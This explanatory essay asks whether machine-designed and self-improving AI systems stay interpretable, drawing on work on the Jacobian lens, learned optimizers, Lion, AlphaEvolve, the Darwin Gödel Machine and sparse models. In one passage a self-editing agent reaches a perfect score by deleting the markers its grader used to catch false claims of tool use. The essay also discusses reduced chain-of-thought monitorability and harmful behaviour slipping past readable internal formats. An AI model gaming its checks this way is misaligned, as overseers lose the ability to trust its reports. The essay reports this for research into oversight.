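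The *Jacobian lens* multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ before applying the output table. In the two-dimensional example, $J_\ell$ would turn $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, and the lens would correctly show "spider". If $J_\ell$ changes nothing, the result is the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model can generally put into words, including ones it isn't about to say.

### A readable format that nobody designed

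Gurnee and colleagues used this lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model from Anthropic. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activity alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

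They repeated this with 50 questions that needed one unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the concepts produced the answer matching the new one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Predicting what an edit will do is better evidence of understanding than a plausible list of words, because a lens could produce such a list even if the model used none of it.

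Many different parts of the model also used the same format. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 192 such swaps, with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swapping countries worked best and swapping number words worked worst. The weights provided further evidence, since the next layer amplified directions that matched words by up to about ten times as much as random directions.

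This is the best evidence so far for Pope's argument about shared formats. Nobody designed this format or trained the model to make it readable, and it was there before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a common format is useful because the model can write a result once and many circuits can read it, which is close to Pope's reasoning. This finding also weakens Cannell's comparison with a modern computer, whose readable inputs and outputs reveal little about its inside, because in this model the output format extends well into the middle layers.

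But the readable format accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity at any layer, with about 25 words active at a time. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens showed almost nothing meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing a person could read or their lens fails there.

The low percentage understates how important the readable format is for some tasks. In reasoning that relied on an intermediate concept, most of what affected the answer passed through the small part of the concept's representation that people can read. The researchers split the representation into this part, which matched words, and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also prevented the remainder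 from affecting the readable part.

Other tasks didn't depend on it at all. Given a Spanish passage, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed both answers, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it was tracking the width internally, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, the count appeared, and editing it changed the answer.

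Anthropic says the readable format is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer involves the format. An interpreter who sees nothing suspicious in the lens learns much less about the model's well-practised behaviour than about its deliberate reasoning.

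The lens has other limits. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could come from a thought about a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Some lists made no sense to the researchers.

A self-optimizing system could make the lens outdated by redesigning itself, but a new lens needs only about a thousand prompts and one table per layer. It also needs derivatives through the finished network, which are usually available whatever learning rule trained the network. Researchers could therefore replace the lens much faster than they could redo thousands of hours of work on circuits, though checking that the new readings were accurate would take longer than building the new lens.

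### Codes that nobody outside needs to read

Gurnee and colleagues suggest why the format consists of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so storing intermediate results in a form close to tokens reduces the translation needed. Its inputs are also mostly text, which might matter just as much. They predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the format. If they are right, the format is readable because people supplied the text, and a system whose parts learned mainly from one another might not have a readable format.

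Experiments in which agents learn to communicate support this concern. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two networks learned to play a guessing game. One could see an object's colour, shape and style, and the other had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with it. They received rewards only for right answers. Most of the codes they invented worked almost perfectly, but people couldn't interpret them.

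With 64 possible objects and enough symbols, for example, the agent that saw the object could give each object its own symbol. Such a code has no word for "red". The codes became more like human language when the researchers allowed fewer symbols and took away one agent's memory, because the agents then had to reuse symbols for colours and shapes in different combinations. Limiting communication made the code easier to read, as adding a cost on connections did for the wiring.

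Language models already have a format for long reasoning that people can read, the *chain of thought*, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the readable internal format harmed a model's arithmetic much less when the model could write out its steps, so written text can evidently do part of what the internal format does. But each token carries little information, because the model has to compress thousands of numbers into one choice from its vocabulary.

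Removing that bottleneck is an obvious way to make a model more efficient. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a model's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. Such a vector could hold several possible next steps at once, which helped on problems that required searching through alternatives. Two models could exchange vectors in the same way. People would then need a tool like the Jacobian lens to decode each step, and training would no longer force the steps to correspond to words.

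In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses looped transformers. These run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before producing a token. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, even if the design did not make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

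A system that reasons in words isn't necessarily easy to interpret either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When machines and people can read the same format

A format that many parts share is easier to study than many private ones, because an interpreter has to learn only one. But a shared format can still be unreadable. The agents in the guessing game shared a code that was meaningless to everyone else.

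Two other conditions helped make the format in Claude readable. The model learned from human text and had to answer in it, so the format started close to words. Many different circuits also used the same representations, so a change that suited one pair of circuits would have disrupted the others. In the guessing game, the agents started without a human language and communicated only with each other.

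A self-optimizing system would probably keep a format that people could partly read if it learned from text, answered in text and had many parts reading the same signals. Little would keep the format readable if the system rewarded its parts only for results and let them exchange vectors freely. This arrangement may well be faster, so a system that optimized only its performance could move towards it even if nothing rewarded concealment. People who wanted to keep the readable format would then have to check after each redesign that editing it still changed the system's behaviour as they predicted.

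## What machine-designed learning systems have looked like inside

Nobody can yet examine the inside of a system that redesigns all of itself. But machines have designed learning rules, programs, network layouts and a circuit on a chip, and people have studied the results. How much they could understand depended largely on what the machine was free to change.

### Learning rules stored in a network's weights

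People usually write the learning rule by hand. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and the common refinements have names. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients, so a weight keeps moving in a direction that has been reducing the error. Clipping limits the effect of an unusually large gradient. A schedule changes the step size during training, and adaptive methods take smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large.

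A *learned optimizer* replaces these formulas with a trained network. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained one for each of four small problems, from fitting straight lines to training a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each optimizer was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. For every weight $x$, it received only the latest gradient $g$, updated its state $h$ and read off a change to the weight:

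$$h^{k+1} = F(h^k, g^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + w^{\top} h^{k+1}.$$

With ordinary momentum, $h$ is a single number and $F$ is a short formula, whereas in a learned optimizer $h$ is a long list of numbers and $F$ is whatever function training produced. All four learned optimizers beat three standard hand-written rules on the measure the optimizers were trained for, even after the researchers had tuned those rules separately for each problem.

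The researchers used two tools to find out how. The first was to hold the optimizer's state fixed and plot the change it would make to a weight against the gradient it received. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the step size. Clipping flattens the ends of the line, momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and adaptive methods change its slope. The second was to look for states in which the optimizer would stay put as long as the gradient didn't change. Near such a state, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and the researchers could rewrite it as a set of separate running totals:

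$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}.$$

This is momentum, and $\beta_j$ sets how long past gradients affect each total. In some optimizers, the learned value of $\beta$ exactly matched the best hand-tuned setting.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found clipping in the learned optimizers, and schedules in two of the four. They found one new mechanism, which had much the same effect as the familiar adaptive methods. When large gradients kept arriving, the optimizer's state drifted towards the end of an S-shaped curve, where it responded less strongly to any gradient. The optimizer for handwritten digits also used different step sizes in different layers, though they warn that it might have been tracking some other property that varies with the layer.

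Most of what training had found was already in the textbooks, which is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret these systems. But the tasks were small, and the researchers say they still lack a picture of how the mechanisms fit together. They also knew which mechanisms to look for, and they ask "how would we know?" if an optimizer had learned a completely new technique.

Later work has produced much stronger learned rules. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that learned the rule by which such agents learn. The rule is itself a network that determines how an agent changes its behaviour. It also trains the agent to make predictions, and nobody specifies in advance what these should be about. According to one reader's summary,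 *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked on benchmarks not used during discovery, including the game NetHack. A version learned from more varied environments did better still.

Oh and colleagues could partly work out what the predictions meant. The predictions were related to events such as upcoming large rewards, and to how undecided the agent would be between its actions. Knowing this is far from enough to write the rule down.

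Researchers sometimes write a formula to describe a learning rule that a machine has found. For *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues trained a network to act as a reinforcement-learning rule, then studied the network and wrote a short formula based on its behaviour. Such a formula is readable, but it can contain only what the researchers noticed.

### Lion, a learning rule found as a program

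Researchers can also search for a learning rule among programs. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW, the standard rule for training large networks, and let an evolutionary search rewrite it. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it picked two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. It scored a program by using it to train a small network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Random sampling alone would not have been enough, since the best of two million randomly generated programs was still much worse than AdamW.

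The result was Lion. For each weight $\theta$, it stores one running average of past gradients, $m$, and takes three steps when a new gradient $g$ arrives:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\mathrm{sign}$ turns a positive number into 1 and a negative one into −1. By default, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$.

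Suppose a weight is 0.5, its running average is 0.2 and the new gradient is −1, with $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then

$$c = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.08,$$

which is positive, so its sign is 1. The weight changes by $-0.0003 \times (1 + 0.5) = -0.00045$, to 0.49955, and the running average becomes $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.01 = 0.188$. Plain gradient descent would have raised this weight, since the gradient is negative, but here the older gradients outvote the new one. A gradient of −3 would have made $c$ equal to −0.12 and reversed the vote. The size of $c$ doesn't matter otherwise, because only its sign enters the update.

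Anyone who knows some algebra can follow this rule, but it is a simplified version of what the search produced. The raw program had 21 statements, many of which did nothing. One stored the sign of a variable under a name that the next statement overwrote. Another set the step-size variable to the tangent of 1.457 after the program had finished using it. In five runs that Chen and colleagues examined, about 70 percent of statements were redundant by the end. The search needed some of these redundant statements, because each mutation changes only one statement, and a useful change that takes several statements has to start with some that don't yet do anything.

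An automatic check traced which statements could affect the output and cut the program to 12. People did the rest. They removed a hyperbolic cosine because the next training step overwrote its result before using it, which the automatic check had missed because it looked at one step at a time. They removed an arcsine and a clipping operation after finding that Lion worked just as well without them. They recognised that three of the statements together computed $m/\sqrt{m^2}$, which is just the sign of $m$. Finally, they merged two odd-looking averages. With rounded constants, the program computed

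$$a = 0.1\,g + 0.9\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,a - 0.1\,g,$$

and putting the first into the second gives $v_{\text{new}} = 0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$, an ordinary running average. Six statements remained.

The published rule is therefore a simplified version of the one the search found. Experiments, rather than algebra, justified removing the arcsine and the clipping, and with the unrounded constants the factor of 0.99 would be about 0.998. These differences matter little for Lion, because people tested the simplified version thoroughly and use that one, but they would matter if a self-optimizing system kept running the original while people studied a simplified copy.

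Reading Lion's code also doesn't explain why it trains networks well. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a network generalise. In one comparison, an image classifier trained with Lion did worse than one trained with AdamW on the training images but about 2 percentage points better on new ones. Lion's advantage also varies. It matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute on one set of images, but on some large language datasets the difference wasn't statistically significant.

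When Chen and colleagues stopped their search early, it tended to produce variants of AdamW, including two that resembled rules people had already published. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates. These results fit Pope's expectation that searches will settle on a few good designs, though a search that starts from AdamW may just have stayed close to it.

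### AlphaEvolve and the scheduling rule

Earlier systems made random edits to short programs, while newer ones use language models to make the edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind in which a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Language models read earlier attempts with their scores and propose edits. The system runs the edited programs and stores the promising ones in a database, which it draws on for the next round. An earlier system of this kind evolved 10 to 20 lines of code at most, but AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds.

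One of its results decides where jobs run in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processing power and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, nobody can use those processors. For each machine that could take a job, the rule computes the share of its free processing power that the job would use, $c$, and the share of its free memory, $m$. It then gives the machine the score

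$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.25$ and scores −2.5. A machine with 20 processors and 5 gigabytes free has $c = 0.1$ and $m = 0.8$, so it scores about −9. The rule picks the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 18 processors with only 1 gigabyte to share. The last two terms have a minimum sum of 2, reached when the two shares are equal, so they favour machines on which the job would take an equal share of each free resource. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

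A person can read the whole rule and work out roughly why it helps. The two shares are called "residuals" in the code, which suggests what is left over, but they measure what the job would take. This is a minor example of the problem with labels that Wentworth warned about.

Google tested the rule in a simulator, then used it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. People also limited what could go wrong by having the rule rank only machines that another program has already found suitable, the kind of restriction that computer security engineers recommend.

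The scheduling improvement is a formula with four terms, so it is not the black box that *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls it. The description fits AlphaEvolve's most famous result better. That result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and it consists of a long set of coefficients. Anyone can check the coefficients by multiplying everything out, but according to *ResearchEVO*, no human can explain why they are the best ones.

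AlphaEvolve found those coefficients by writing a program to search for them, which is how it mostly works in mathematics, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). People can read the search program, but what it finds may remain a list of unexplained numbers, much as a short learning rule can produce an unreadable network. The search program is also harder to read than the scheduling rule. The program behind the 48 multiplications went through 15 rounds of edits, which added noise in several places, a clipping threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and a step that randomly replaces values. The code has comments on what most of these are for, but a language model wrote them, and the score only shows whether the program as a whole works.

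### Agents that edit their own code

While AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program that makes it an agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help.

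The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one several generations later. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second benchmark with several programming languages.

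The changes were easy to describe. The agents gained better tools for editing code, better ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. But the language model inside them did not change, so it is no easier to interpret. Even an edit that people can read may have effects they can't predict from the code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that works well in one set-up but confuses the agent in another, because its value depends on how the model was trained.

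In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring function needed to detect the fault. The score alone would have suggested success, but the archive held each version as code with a known parent, so people could find the edit responsible.

The agent couldn't change some parts of the system, such as how parents were chosen from the archive. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also retrain their own language model, but they left this for later because of the cost and complexity.

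Other systems have fewer limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by looking at whole lineages of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

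Gödel Agent changes itself by *monkey patching*, or replacing parts of a program while it is running. This could make the agent harder to interpret, because the files on disk may no longer match the program in memory. Without a log of the patches, someone reading the files would then see only an earlier version of the agent.

### Searched architectures

Machines were designing network architectures well before language models could write code. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2018), Barret Zoph and colleagues had one network propose small modules made of standard operations, such as filters and averages. They tested each proposal on small images, then stacked many copies of the best module to make a large image classifier.

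A module like this fits in a one-page diagram, and an engineer would recognise every operation in it because people chose the list of operations. The connections between them can look arbitrary, and the search produces no explanation for them. As with human-designed networks, the diagram doesn't show what the trained weights compute. Nobody seems to have tested whether architectures found by search are easier or harder to interpret than equally capable human designs, although this is probably the simplest version of the comparison that would settle Pope and Cannell's dispute.

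Language models now also propose changes to architectures and can give reasons for them. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with an image classifier for which a language model suggests increasing the number of blocks from three to six so that the network can learn more complex features. That explanation may well be right, but the model wrote it before the change was tested, and a higher score wouldn't show that the change worked for that reason.

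### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

One of the smallest machine-designed objects may also be the most opaque. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip made of simple cells that software can rewire, and let an evolutionary search set the 1,800 bits that control a 10-by-10 corner of it. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It had no clock to make this easy, and a signal crosses each cell in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

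The search tested each candidate on the real chip for five seconds. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Earlier circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were made to work as logic gates, which are either on or off, but the search could use any behavior of the transistors inside them.

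To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced every wire that could eventually affect the output, which left about half the cells. He then fixed cells at constant values one by one, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary, but his trace had missed several of these because no path of wires connected them to the output. Fixing one of them severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he couldn't say which.

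The circuit also depended on conditions that nobody had meant it to use. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the laboratory had gone through while it evolved, but began to fail when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and 100 more generations of evolution restored it.

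Thompson's explanation applies beyond circuits. Human engineers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts interact, and repeat this at each level, because they couldn't design the system otherwise. An evolutionary search doesn't depend on anyone understanding the parts, so it doesn't have to keep to the boundaries that would make the result understandable. Thompson added nothing to his search that favoured modular circuits, and he wasn't surprised that it didn't produce one.

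He also proposed that the search test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a design that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly. His aim was to make circuits reliable, but this would probably have made them easier to analyse too, since fewer accidental physical effects could have contributed to their behaviour.

### Weights that change in use

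A system that rewrites its own weights while people use it would come closest to what Cannell described, and research versions exist. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a language model to write study notes from a new text and then update its weights by training on those notes. They rewarded the model when its updated version answered questions more accurately, which taught it to write better notes.

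People can read the notes, which is more than they get from ordinary training, but they can't tell from them what the model learned or what else the weight update changed. Few researchers seem to have tried to interpret such updates. Tools for ordinary models should still work on any one version, so the difficulty would mostly be the number of versions. Rebuilding a Jacobian lens takes about a thousand prompts, so rebuilding it for every version of a model that had updated itself after each of 1,000 conversations would take about a million.

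Learning rules can improve themselves in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues mention work from 2021 in which learned optimizers helped train themselves. This is small-scale recursive self-improvement, and it happens entirely in the weights, so it leaves no readable edits.

### Where the readable results came from

| What the machine designed | What it could change | What people could read afterwards |
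|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers | Weights | Several named mechanisms, but not how they fit together |
| Lion | Short programs | Every step, after automatic and manual tidying |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Code | Every step, and roughly why it helps |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed language model | Every edit, but not the model |
| Tone-detecting circuit | The wiring of a real chip | The wiring, but not every cause |

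Searches over code mostly produced results that people could read, while searches over weights or physical hardware often didn't. This is partly because people designed the language the code was written in. Chen and colleagues gave their search about 45 mathematical functions, so any program it found could contain only named operations. They chose programs over networks partly because programs are easier to analyse.

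Not everything a self-optimizing system might design would be this readable. Lion and the scheduling rule are short because their jobs are simple enough for a short rule. Engineers don't use evolutionary code search to build a system that translates Finnish, because a program that held all the necessary knowledge would be enormous, as Byrnes argued. For now, that knowledge goes into weights. Researchers have also rarely tried different kinds of search on the same problem. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of such comparisons for learning rules, so some of the difference in readability may come from the problems rather than the search method.

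Simplifying the result was usually a separate step, and the search itself often made it necessary. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the share of useless statements rose as the search went on. These were easy to remove because a program could trace which statements had no effect. The later steps needed people who could recognise a sign function written in an unfamiliar form, and they were manageable because only 12 statements were left. A program of 100,000 statements would need far more of this work, and each simplification that relies on an experiment would need its own test.

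Chen and colleagues thought tidying the programs might improve performance as well as readability, because simpler programs were more likely to work on problems larger than those used in the search. AlphaEvolve can include simplicity, as judged by a language model, in a program's score. If running useless statements used up its compute, a self-optimizing system would benefit from removing them, but it would benefit less from choosing good names.

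### How far Cannell's forecast has come true

Cannell predicted in 2021 that meta-optimization would take over from human designers within the decade. Machines have since taken over a lot of that work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 percent in February.

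Both figures come from the company, and its own models produced the ratings behind the second. People still supervised the work it counted as led by Claude. The first figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build. If a researcher thinks of an experiment and Claude writes all the code, Claude's share is 100 percent. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast, and it brings the forecast much closer to coming true than it was a year ago.

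AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini language models, helped train their successors by finding a better way to divide up a calculation used in training. The calculation became 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and work that had taken engineers months took days. AlphaEvolve changed only how the hardware carries out the calculation and left the mathematics the same, so a researcher trying to interpret the resulting model wouldn't have noticed any difference.

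The architecture and learning rule, which Cannell thought mattered most, have changed less. People still seem to choose the architectures of frontier models. Most are versions of the transformer, which people invented in 2017, and the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra is a variation on it. The models still learn by some form of gradient descent. Companies publish little about their newest models, so automated search may have chosen more of the details than outsiders know. But there is no public sign of a frontier model that keeps revising its own architecture and learning rule as it runs, the case where Cannell expected interpretability to fail.

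People also still do much of the work of deciding what counts as an improvement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

The forecast also seems to be coming true in a different way than Cannell described. He expected optimization to work directly on networks, as it did when learned features replaced hand-designed ones. So far, language models that write code have done most of the automation, so people can read the changes they make. This helps interpretability researchers, and Cannell's argument gave little reason to expect it.

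His point about speed still applies, though. Suppose 100 engineers each write and review 100 lines of code a day, and a model raises the output to 50,000 lines while the engineers can still review only 10,000. Every line is readable, but the engineers read only a fifth of them. They know as little about the rest as they would about the inside of a network, at least until something goes wrong and someone reads the code.

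## Architectures designed to be readable, and what they cost

Lion was readable partly because people had chosen the functions that the search could use. People can similarly restrict a network by choosing, before training, a design that makes the result easier to follow. Several groups have done this in small models, but the models usually performed worse or needed more computing as a result. A self-optimizing system would face this tradeoff at every redesign.

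### Training a network with almost no weights

In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained them to predict Python code. A training step begins in the usual way, with gradients and a small change $\Delta W$ to each table of weights. The procedure then keeps the $k$ largest entries of the table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

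$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W).$$

If a table contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, and the rule keeps half the entries, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so one can return if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than a weight that was kept. Training starts with every weight in use and gradually lowers the share that is kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

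To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. Every node (a neuron, or one channel through which a layer reads or writes) got an on/off switch. A node that is off outputs its average activity over the training data, whatever the input. With the weights fixed, a second round of training set the switches to minimise

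$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes left on}).$$

The researchers compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which means the model typically assigns the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They measured each circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its remaining nodes. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

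The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

A circuit that tracks nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, so the model would close one bracket when it needed to close two. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Nobody had noticed the error before, so predicting it is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

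But this circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 weights connecting them to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. They doubted anyone could trace the circuit without already having the task in mind. On more complex tasks, they found that concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Whether the small circuits are real

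*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although the advantage was slight on one of the three tasks. Drori also checked whether the search for a circuit could find one that the model doesn't use. In a deliberately absurd task, the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

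Switching off most of a network changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, which can change what they do. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the extracted circuit. Gao and colleagues had shown that deleting a circuit badly damages the model's performance on the task, so the nodes matter, but they might work differently in isolation. The prediction about long lists is stronger evidence because the researchers tested it on the whole model.

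Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* supports this view, because it finds short rules for single weights without extracting circuits. On the strictest test, the rules worked for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, but for only 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models.

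### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Scattered zero weights save little time on graphics processors, which work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. On one widely used chip, the circuits that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Special hardware wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

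The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the method comes "at a terrible cost". He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it to get clean circuits.

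Sparsity doesn't always take this much computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training data are limited, sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. But the level of sparsity in that study was chosen for efficiency, and a network can have many zeros without being readable.

### Other designs that people can read

Cannell doubted that software would develop specialised regions, because connections in software have no physical length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave them one. Their *brain-inspired modular training* assigns each neuron a position in a plane and adds a wiring cost to the loss:

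$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|,$$

where $d$ is the length of a connection and $w$ its weight. (A smaller term penalises the constants.) Every so often, the procedure also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring.

A network trained on two formulas that shared no inputs split into two separate parts, visible in a drawing of its connections. Another network, trained to add numbers on a 59-hour clock, formed three parts. It got every sum right with all three, but only 15 to 34 percent right when the researchers removed one, which suggested to them that the parts were voting. These networks were small enough to train on a laptop, and the researchers judged how readable they were mostly by looking at them.

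Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once, without restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies this to a five-layer model trained on children's stories. In each layer of neurons, only the 8 with the strongest responses, out of 8,192, stay active. A language model tests a neuron by describing the text that activates it most, then using only that description to guess whether the neuron will fire on new examples. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for random guessing.

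Across 35 models, the prediction loss roughly followed

$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the neuron layers relative to the rest of the model and $K$ is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 without increasing the loss takes layers about 2.3 times as wide. This makes sparsity look cheap, but both of those settings are already sparse. The dense model with the same loss had layers only an eighth as wide. The sparse model also has to calculate all 8,192 responses to find the 8 strongest.

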